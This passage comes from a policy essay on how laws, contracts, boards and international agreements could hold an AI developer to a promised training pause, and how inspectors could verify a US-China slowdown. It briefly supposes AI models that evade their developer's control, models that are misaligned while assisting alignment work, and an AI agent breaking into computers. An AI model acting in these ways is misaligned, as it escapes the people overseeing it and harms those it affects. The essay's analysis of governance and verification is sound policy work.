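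SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. If Alder meant what it said on 1 March, the announcement probably didn't break this rule, but telling a journalist on 1 May that training is still paused probably would. The act is therefore more useful against a cover-up than against the early restart.

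Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. A lawsuit could easily outlast the two months Alder gained, and the act provides for fines but not for an order to stop training.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it follows much of California's approach, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's law, it does not cover a promise made only on a website, because that promise is not part of a safety framework. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An auditor might discover a breach that happened when no evaluator was present, but in this case the audit would come more than six months after the pause should have ended.

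Congress could also remove the state rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would stop states for three years from enforcing laws specifically about the development of AI models, according to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026). States would keep their power over how people use AI, but Alder's promise concerns only development, where states would lose power.

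### The EU AI Act

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. The developer of a model that poses systemic risks must assess and reduce those risks and adequately protect the model against theft. The act has no rule about keeping a voluntary promise to pause. It also excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, so Alder could argue that its half-trained model is outside the rules.

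But Alder already sells other models in Europe, and the hired attackers showed that it protects those models' weights badly. The Commission could demand documents, evaluate the models and, if necessary, restrict their sale or withdraw them from the market. It could also fine Alder up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Any penalty would be for poor security, and the abandoned goals would help show that Alder knew about the problem.

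If Alder has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, the Commission has a second argument. Signatories agree to keep developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Alder makes that judgement itself, but would find it hard to defend calling the risks acceptable so soon after failing its own test.

### Promises to customers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices nationwide. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency has applied this rule to broken promises, mostly about privacy. In 2012 it finalised a settlement with Facebook over such promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement.

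The FTC would have to show that the pause mattered to Alder's customers, even though they were paying for existing models, not the next one. Amodei unintentionally supported that argument by writing that customers sometimes respond to a company's responsible practices. Business customers who chose Alder for its security would be the best witnesses.

Even if the FTC won, a first case would usually end in an order to stop the deception. Large fines generally come later, if the company breaks the order. Facebook was fined seven years after its order, and a delay like that is much too long to affect a two-month pause.

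### Promises to investors

People who buy shares under a prospectus can sue if it contained a materially false or misleading statement when the shares went on sale. They generally do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. For later statements, such as Alder's announcement, they would have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly and that this caused their loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also bring a case.

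Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 shows how little such a document may promise. Tech Trenches quotes its sentence about the pretraining delay, which describes a decision to wait "for more than a month" and gives no condition for ending the delay. The sentence would still have been true if Anthropic had resumed pretraining after five weeks with the work unfinished. It would have been misleading if the company had already dropped the delay when it sold the shares.

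The same filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. One was that AI might progress faster than the company could evaluate and safeguard its models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the document to mean that Anthropic would not pace the frontier on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Investors who had read such warnings would struggle to claim that fast development surprised them.

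Shareholders may also have no loss to claim for, since an early restart could raise the share price. They lose money only if the price falls when the breach becomes public. If Alder is worth $1 trillion and its shares fall by 2%, investors lose $20 billion on paper. Only those who bought after the misleading statement could claim, and only for the part of the fall that it caused, but their claims could still far exceed any state fine. Securities law is therefore a serious threat to a company that lies about a pause, but it poses almost no threat to one that openly abandons it.

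### Why nobody can enforce the White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It asks for four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee. None of these layers addresses when a company may resume training.

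Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". In it, the signatories write that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. A former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, writes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that a government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could ever prove that a company had broken a commitment worded this way. According to the article, the document uses "will" only where the companies agree to meet regularly about standards.

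Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes a firmer-sounding sentence from the signatories, that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. But the Accord sets no deadline or penalty and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, establishes no common auditor or test method. If Alder had signed it and then advertised an outside audit that never took place, the FTC could perhaps treat the advertisement as deceptive, but the Accord itself would give the agency no new power.

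CFIUS offers a better model. By law, its agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. A similar agreement could prohibit Alder from starting pretraining until a named assessor confirms that it has met both security goals. CFIUS can impose conditions only in connection with foreign investment, so Congress would have to give an agency comparable power over frontier training.

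| Instrument | Does it cover Alder's promise? | Who can act | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if it is in the framework, or if Alder makes false statements about it | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Much the same | New York's attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | No, but it covers the security of models on sale | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover, or withdrawal of a model |
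| Consumer protection law | If it misled customers about something that mattered to them | FTC | An order, then fines for breaking it |
| Securities law | If a false statement misled investors | SEC and shareholders | Penalties and damages |
| White House Accord | No | Nobody | None |

### Amodei's five principles

In November Amodei outlined a law that would deal with Alder more directly. Developers would have to assess the risks of their frontier models, submit to testing and auditing, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a rule for pacing frontier development.

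Companies would assess each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before they sell it. The government could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, observes that the proposal comes close to requiring a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if there was no imminent danger.

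In September, Amodei suggested pacing development by limiting compute for capabilities research or by basing limits on capability thresholds. He now prefers thresholds, which a qualified agency would apply, because they reward a company for making its models safer. But a pretraining run that has just begun has not crossed any threshold. To stop Alder in April, the agency would have to forecast what the finished model could do or treat the failed security test as reason enough.

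The principles also don't make voluntary promises binding. The agency would judge whether Alder's safeguards were adequate, regardless of what the company had said on its website. If the agency thought weaker security was enough, Alder could legally break its promise. A simple addition would let a developer register an exit condition with the agency, which would then have to approve any change to it. Rivals could rely on a registered condition much more than on an announcement.

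The proposal is far from becoming law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that it was poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a bill would still normally need Trump's signature, and he has dismissed calls for a slowdown as coming from "negative forces".

### The bill Anthropic was circulating

Six weeks before that essay, Politico reported that Anthropic's lobbyists had been showing lawmakers a much weaker draft. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes how it would stop a dangerous model:

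1. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically examine the company and its models. The company may pay them, but not according to what they conclude.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk above the bill's threshold of $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, reports it to the department within 72 hours.
3. The department may ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency or official may suspend its development, deployment or internal use.

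The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Alder's restart would almost certainly not qualify. Its new model barely exists, and the risk that someone might one day steal it and do great harm is not imminent.

The draft's threshold for government intervention resembles the one in SB 53, which California uses to define the catastrophic risks that a company must plan for, well before any is imminent. That number of deaths is a reasonable guide to what a safety plan should cover, but it is a very high bar for letting the government step in to prevent them.

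The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and critical incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In return, federal law would require developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents to the Commerce Department. Alder might therefore be freed from part of SB 53 without facing a stronger federal rule about its pause.

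Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's leaked draft bill "pretty reasonable", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Trahan and Obernolte. He says the House bill gives officials much more power to write rules and order an emergency shutdown. He prefers Anthropic's provisions on auditors, who would work continuously and have better access to information. thezvi, who reproduces Bullock's comments in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concludes that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone.

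Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft put the company's June framework into legal language and left out newer ideas, including those on pacing. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Cimino's promise to revise the section on state law so that states clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model. By the end of November, Amodei had written that a federal law should mainly set a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

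Bullock liked the essay but does not believe Anthropic will lobby for what it proposes. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he suggests that others write the strong bill Amodei describes and ask Anthropic whether it supports the bill. This would be a fair test of the company's commitment. Amodei has said that advocating for his principles will be one of his top priorities, but this is another promise with no deadline and no way to measure whether he has kept it.

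### How large would a fine have to be?

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. At that rate, Alder would take in enough to pay the $1 million maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 in eight minutes. The act does not specify whether each day of early training counts as a separate violation. If a court decided that it did, the fine for 61 days could reach $61 million, about eight hours' revenue.

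Revenue overstates what a company can afford, because most of it goes to costs. But the $1 million fine is trivial even compared with profit. At its adjusted operating margin of 11%, Anthropic would earn that much operating profit in a little over an hour.

To deter a company that cares only about money, a fine has to exceed the company's gain from the breach divided by the chance that it has to pay. Suppose Alder gains $500 million (an invented figure) by resuming two months early. If it has a 25% chance of having to pay, the fine must be more than $2 billion. At the third-quarter rate, a year's revenue would be about $67 billion, so the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be just about enough. If an embedded evaluator raises the chance to 90%, a fine of about $560 million would be enough.

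Lawmakers could raise the maximum fine, or set it as a share of revenue as the EU does. But an order to stop training has an advantage over any fine because it takes away most of what the company hoped to gain by breaking its promise, even when nobody can estimate that gain. Since what the company gains is time, the order has to come within days, with a full hearing afterwards.

Even a small fine can be useful, because a court's finding that Alder lied could drive away customers and staff and lead shareholders to sue. These consequences will matter least to a company that expects the new model to put it far ahead of its rivals.

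### Who would control the power to stop training?

A government that can stop a training run within days can also use that power against a company it dislikes. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about this. According to CNA, the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export controls later made the company suspend two models, which were offline from 12 June until 1 July. Whatever the merits of those decisions, they show that Washington can already stop a product very quickly, using powers that Congress did not design for AI safety.

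Bullock accepts that someone who distrusts the executive might reasonably want weaker shutdown powers. To address this concern, Amodei proposed in June that the power be limited to four kinds of risk and that protection against political favouritism be added. In November he also asked for a defined administrative process.

Anthropic's draft relies on a judge, which is probably its best safeguard. Congress could keep the judge but lower the threshold for acting. For example, a court could suspend Alder's training for 30 days on evidence that the company had missed a registered security goal, then hear both sides before extending the order. An official with a grudge would still have to produce that evidence, and if it was wrong, Alder would lose at most a month of training.

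The opposite danger is that the agency becomes too friendly with developers. Westover warns that approving safety cases would become a formality. That is a strong objection if the agency has to decide whether a model is safe, but a weaker one in Alder's case, where officials only have to check whether the attackers got in. The agency could still accept vague goals at the outset, so it should publish each condition before the pause begins.

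Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the draft bill concentrates power in one agency under a president who favours self-regulation. Leaving states free to act would reduce this risk, since a company would also have to win over several attorneys general, but it would give companies more rules to follow.

Those rules would add to the advantage that critics say regulation gives incumbents. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic has just sold $81 billion of shares. A company trying to catch up has far less to spend on compliance. If compliance cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, it would take 0.03% of Alder's revenue but 4% of the revenue of a company with $500 million in revenue. Exempting smaller companies helps, although Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether exemptions spare them the burden.

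A rule that developers must keep their promises imposes a relatively light burden, because a company that has made no promises has no compliance to prove. But the rule also makes promising nothing the safest legal strategy, so some minimum requirements have to apply to every frontier developer, whether or not it has announced a pause.

### Money, contracts and boards

Alder could make its promise more credible without waiting for Congress. It could place $600 million in escrow with a neutral third party, who would return the money only if an evaluator confirmed that Alder met both goals before resuming training. If the chance of detection is 90%, this deposit is slightly more than the $560 million needed to remove the gain from cheating.

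A company's announcement is usually not a contract, because nobody gives the company anything in return. An escrow agreement can be one, but American courts may refuse to enforce a payment that looks like a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the harm. It would be safer for Alder to hand over the money at the start and get it back only if it keeps its promise. Lawyers would still have to draft the agreement carefully, and the evaluator who decides whether Alder kept its promise must not receive the forfeited money.

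Commercial contracts could also help hold a developer to its promise. A data centre operator might agree not to turn on the chips reserved for Alder's next run until it received the evaluator's certificate. Large customers might gain the right to cancel without a fee if Alder resumed early. But both sides can agree to change a contract, and a data centre owner that would earn more from an early restart has no reason to object. The contract should therefore give an independent party the right to enforce it. If competing developers sign the same agreement, it also raises antitrust problems.

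A board could stop the restart fastest, since it needs neither a lawsuit nor a new law. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a safety committee of its non-profit parent could halt the release of a model. The committee's veto is backed by public officials, but halting a release would not have prevented Alder from training.

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect directors. But according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule it. He adds that it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A board-level veto can bind Alder only if the people who want to resume training cannot remove the people who hold it. The directors must also hear from the evaluator directly, or they may learn about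 the restart too late to stop it.

### Liability after the slowdown ends

Suppose that in 2028 thieves steal Alder's new model through a weakness that the hired attackers had found, and use the model to shut down several hospitals. Injured patients sue for negligence. They can use the promise, whether or not it was legally binding, as evidence that Alder knew about the danger, had identified a precaution and thought it practical.

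American courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. In an example with invented numbers, waiting two months would have cost Alder $500 million and reduced the chance of a $20 billion disaster by five percentage points. The expected harm avoided would have been $1 billion, so Alder should have waited.

The patients would also have to prove that the missing security work would have prevented their harm. If an employee leaked the model in a way that neither goal would have prevented, the broken promise would help their case much less. Alder might say that only the criminals were to blame, but it had predicted attacks of this kind.

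Amodei wants companies to remain responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI safety law. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors people could sue it over harm its models cause. A company could still face such lawsuits long after a pause ends. But lawsuits compensate people only after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe could cause more damage than the company could pay for or leave nobody to sue. Amodei and thezvi both conclude that liability cannot replace regulation.

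Liability may even discourage companies from making useful promises. The patients would have had less evidence against Alder if it had never published its goals, so its lawyers may advise it to keep the next set private. A law requiring every frontier developer to publish its exit conditions would remove most of the advantage of keeping them private.

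## Could governments hold each other to a slowdown?

American law cannot stop a Chinese developer, so a slowdown that outlasts America's lead would need an agreement between governments. They would have to settle what to limit, where to set the limit, how to inspect, what to do about a breach and when to lift the limit. Whether they can agree on the rest may depend on inspection. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that the political chances of an agreement can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying.

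### Two proposals

MIRI researchers have written the full legal text of a proposed agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). People could keep using existing models.

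Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Their draft therefore limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it |
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
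| Further training of a model older than the agreement, with more than 10²³ | Banned |

The top limit is about a third of the computation that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so it would prohibit training runs as large as some that developers had completed by 2025. Within 120 days, states would also have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work.

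The draft suggests lifting the halt's restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. It doesn't say how to measure these conditions or what level would be enough. The United States and China can each veto changes to the agreement, so either could prolong the halt indefinitely, although the other could withdraw with a year's notice.

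The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to an outline, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI advances rapidly in the early 2030s under joint regulation. In the mid-2030s, when models are about as capable as human geniuses, the two countries pause for alignment research. They later deploy millions of these AIs. Auditors track 98.5% of AI chips at monitored "whitesites".

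The two plans therefore stop AI development at different points. MIRI's draft is meant to stop it before models can automate AI research, because after that inspectors would have to police how people use models as well as how they train them. Plan A lets development continue past that point, presumably so that the models can help with alignment. Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to rely on that help, since the first models able to give it might be misaligned, or not good enough to solve the problem quickly.

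Hidden chips also matter more during a halt than while AI development continues under Plan A. Suppose the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100s (an invented figure) and 1.5% of them are untracked. A cheat with all 300,000 untracked chips would probably fall behind while everyone else was still developing AI on the tracked ones, but during a halt the cheat would be the only one making progress. Plan A would face this problem too once its own pause began.

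### How could inspectors detect cheating?

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | New chips leaving factories, large data centres | Small clusters, some chips already sold | Partly: sales records, but no world register |
| Inspecting data centres | Whether chips are present and what they are doing | Undeclared sites | For nuclear plants, but not under any AI agreement |
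| On-chip mechanisms | A chip's location and type of work, from a distance | Older chips, tampering | Not in a form that would resist a determined state |
| Intelligence gathering | Hidden construction, power use, suspicious purchases | Small projects, work inside military sites | Yes |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret research, false declarations | Small teams that keep quiet | For nuclear work, but not under any AI agreement |

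New chips are the easiest to count, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. China is building its own supply chain, which inspectors would also have to monitor.

Finding chips already in use is harder. Scher and colleagues judge how easily states could locate clusters of various sizes, and calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the draft's top limit. The table extends that calculation to larger clusters and to a training run a thousand times larger.

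| H100s in the cluster | How easy to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Quite difficult | 4 months | 320 years |

A state could therefore technically violate the agreement with a cluster that nobody finds. But with today's methods, a very large training run needs either a data centre that other governments would probably notice or far more time than a cheating state has.

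At declared sites, inspectors mainly need to distinguish training from the use of existing models. Chips exchange much more data during training, so inspectors could connect the chips with cables that are too slow for training but fast enough for ordinary use. They could also rerun a sample of jobs to check that the operator had described them correctly. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because much of it consists of running a model on practice tasks.

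On-chip mechanisms could let inspectors monitor chips remotely. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues expected that it would take another two to five years to develop versions able to resist a competent state. Adding them to existing chips might take one or two more years, even if states already knew where the chips were. Plan A assumes one or two years for its verification technology. Until such mechanisms work, inspectors would have to stay at the data centres or make sure the chips were switched off.

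For undeclared sites, the draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, the number the United States once sought to check for nuclear tests. Suppose a state hides one cluster among 200 plausible buildings. Twenty random inspections would have a 10% chance of finding it, or 50% if intelligence narrowed the list to 40 buildings. Inspectors would therefore depend heavily on intelligence from spies and satellites.

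The draft also has a serious gap because it would let the United States and China each refuse a challenge inspection of their own territory. Such an inspection needs the consent of everyone on the agreement's executive council, and those two countries are its only members at first. Refusing would look suspicious, but it would also give a country that was cheating more time.

Critics of Plan A doubt that better equipment would be enough. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to calling its verification "trustless", since each state would still have to trust the initial declaration of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and the other side not to use inspections to spy. He adds that monitoring can reveal a breach but cannot give a state a reason to stay in the agreement as the balance of power shifts. The website Algorism calls Plan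 A the best published blueprint, but also considers conduct, rather than technology, its weakest part.

### Why research is harder to police than training

A large training run needs thousands of expensive chips in buildings that draw a lot of power, but a researcher with a better training method may need only a few chips and can carry the idea across a border in their head.

Such ideas would gradually undermine a limit on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 H100s could train it in a week. Over the same period, a run that would now occupy 1,000 H100s for 32 years would shrink to less than five months on the same chips. Progress can also come suddenly, as when the transformer,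 the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself.

The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training methods that could evade inspection, but allows research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. That boundary would cause constant disputes, since a better method for training a medical model may also improve a general one.

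To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Officials could feasibly track so few people, but tens of thousands attend the main AI conferences and millions know the basics. A small team working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers might escape notice. The draft offers whistleblowers asylum, which might encourage a member of such a team to report it.

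Interviews also become less useful as AI takes over the research, because fewer people need to know about a secret project. Scher and colleagues wrote that just running the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much. METR's findings at Anthropic make that harder to assume at the end of 2026. A new agreement might therefore have to restrict research by existing models too, and inspectors would then have to look at what people ask those models to do.

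These powers are the strongest reason to dislike the plan, even if it would work. A government that tracks researchers and inspects private computing could use the same methods against its opponents. Scher and colleagues concede this danger but think a handful of people controlling superintelligence would concentrate power much more. That is a good argument against racing, but it does not make the research ban safe, so any ban should at least be narrow and open to challenge in court.

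### Where the diplomacy stands

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. When Xi visited Washington in late September, they agreed to add a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what each side would tell the other.

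VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes several experts on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to inform each other. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

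The talks since then have stayed within those limits. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). According to the Chinese account, there would be more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Neither government appears to have published results from the round of dialogue planned for November.

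Nothing Trump and Xi have announced would slow AI development. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen he opposed any global regulation that would restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. A hotline is still worth having because it could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Scher and colleagues also list a hotline among the steps governments could take today to prepare for an agreement.

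The Chinese critics who call pacing a "Cold War tactic" suspect that it is meant to hold China back, and American policy gives them some reason to. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, a move China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China says it wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, as Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports.

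Whether a slowdown would hold China back depends on the kind of limit. If both countries could use at most 15% of their compute for capabilities R&D, a country with nine times the other's compute would still have nine times as much for that research. A fixed ceiling on training runs would let China catch up to the ceiling, and Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead under their draft. China therefore has reason to prefer a ceiling, while the United States has reason to prefer a percentage, so negotiators might need to combine the two.

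Britain is trying to involve more countries. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester compact" on AI. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent expert assessment, and public benefit. Burnham cited a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

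The compact is still only a British proposal and does not aim to stop development, according to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Its reporting rules and independent assessments could still help governments verify a later slowdown. The G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until 27 November 2027. Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait that long, and the institute plans to propose technical standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December.

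### Should domestic limits come first?

Lifland and Westover would both begin with American limits, partly to show rivals that the slowdown is serious, and then seek an international agreement. Domestic limits can also come sooner, because Congress or a federal agency can act without waiting for Beijing. They would also provide much of what inspectors need, since a government that already registers its large clusters and makes companies report incidents can show those records to another government.

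Scher and colleagues reply that a halt works only if it covers every country. They expect that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted without enforcement elsewhere, a developer in another country would reach the same level in perhaps a couple of years. If safety work needs a decade, neither halt would be long enough, and the countries that stopped would have given up their lead without preventing the danger.

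Another objection to going first is that a country that has already slowed down has less to offer in return for a rival's restraint. It could keep some bargaining power by setting an end date for its limits and extending them only if others joined. But the date would have to be soon enough to put pressure on negotiators while still leaving them time to reach an agreement.

The two sides agree more about the next step than this suggests. MIRI's staged version of its plan also starts with chip tracking, limited declarations and research on verification, well before any ban. The case for domestic limits is strong when they last months and prepare for inspection. A slowdown of many years is hard to justify without an international agreement, because its benefits depend on what other countries do. Anyone who wants short domestic limits to lead to a longer slowdown should say in advance what the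 country will do if international talks fail.

### What could a state do about a breach?

If states left the agreement at the first violation, a small breach would turn into a race. Under MIRI's draft, a state with a concern first asks for an explanation, which the accused state must give within five days. If the council then approves an inspection, inspectors must get access within 24 hours. After confirming a breach, the council can demand more monitoring, take away AI hardware or call for sanctions.

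The response should match what inspectors find. The examples here combine the draft's measures with some additions:

| Finding | Response short of leaving |
|---|---|
| An incomplete list of chips | An explanation and a recount |
| Unexplained activity at a declared site | The chips stay off until inspectors know what they were doing |
| An undeclared cluster | The state gives up the chips and accepts more inspections |
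| A banned training run | The run stops, inspectors guard the chips, and sanctions follow if the state refuses |

Catching a training run before it finishes is particularly important, because afterwards the state has a model it can copy, and inspectors could never be sure that it had deleted every copy. The draft's procedure takes at least six days, which is fast enough to catch a run that lasts months but too slow to catch one on a 10,000-chip cluster that can pass the limit in 28 hours.

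The council may also be unable to act against its most powerful members, because they can veto its decisions. Another state could still impose trade restrictions or visa bans on its own. A better agreement would set some penalties in advance and apply them without a vote. For example, a country that refused an inspection could automatically stop receiving new chips until it let the inspectors in. China would probably object that this penalty hurts the United States less, since American companies design most AI chips. Each country would therefore need to face a penalty that mattered to it.

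The injured state could instead relax its own limit by a similar amount for a fixed period. That would remove part of the violator's advantage without ending the agreement, but it would speed up the development that both states had agreed to slow.

As a last resort, the draft permits cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Under its terms, countries should not treat measured action of this kind as a provocation. A nuclear power whose data centres were under attack might do so anyway, and a mistaken accusation could start the kind of war that the agreement was partly meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues mention an alternative in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. That would be less violent than a strike, but each side would have to trust the other not to use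 the switch in an unrelated dispute.
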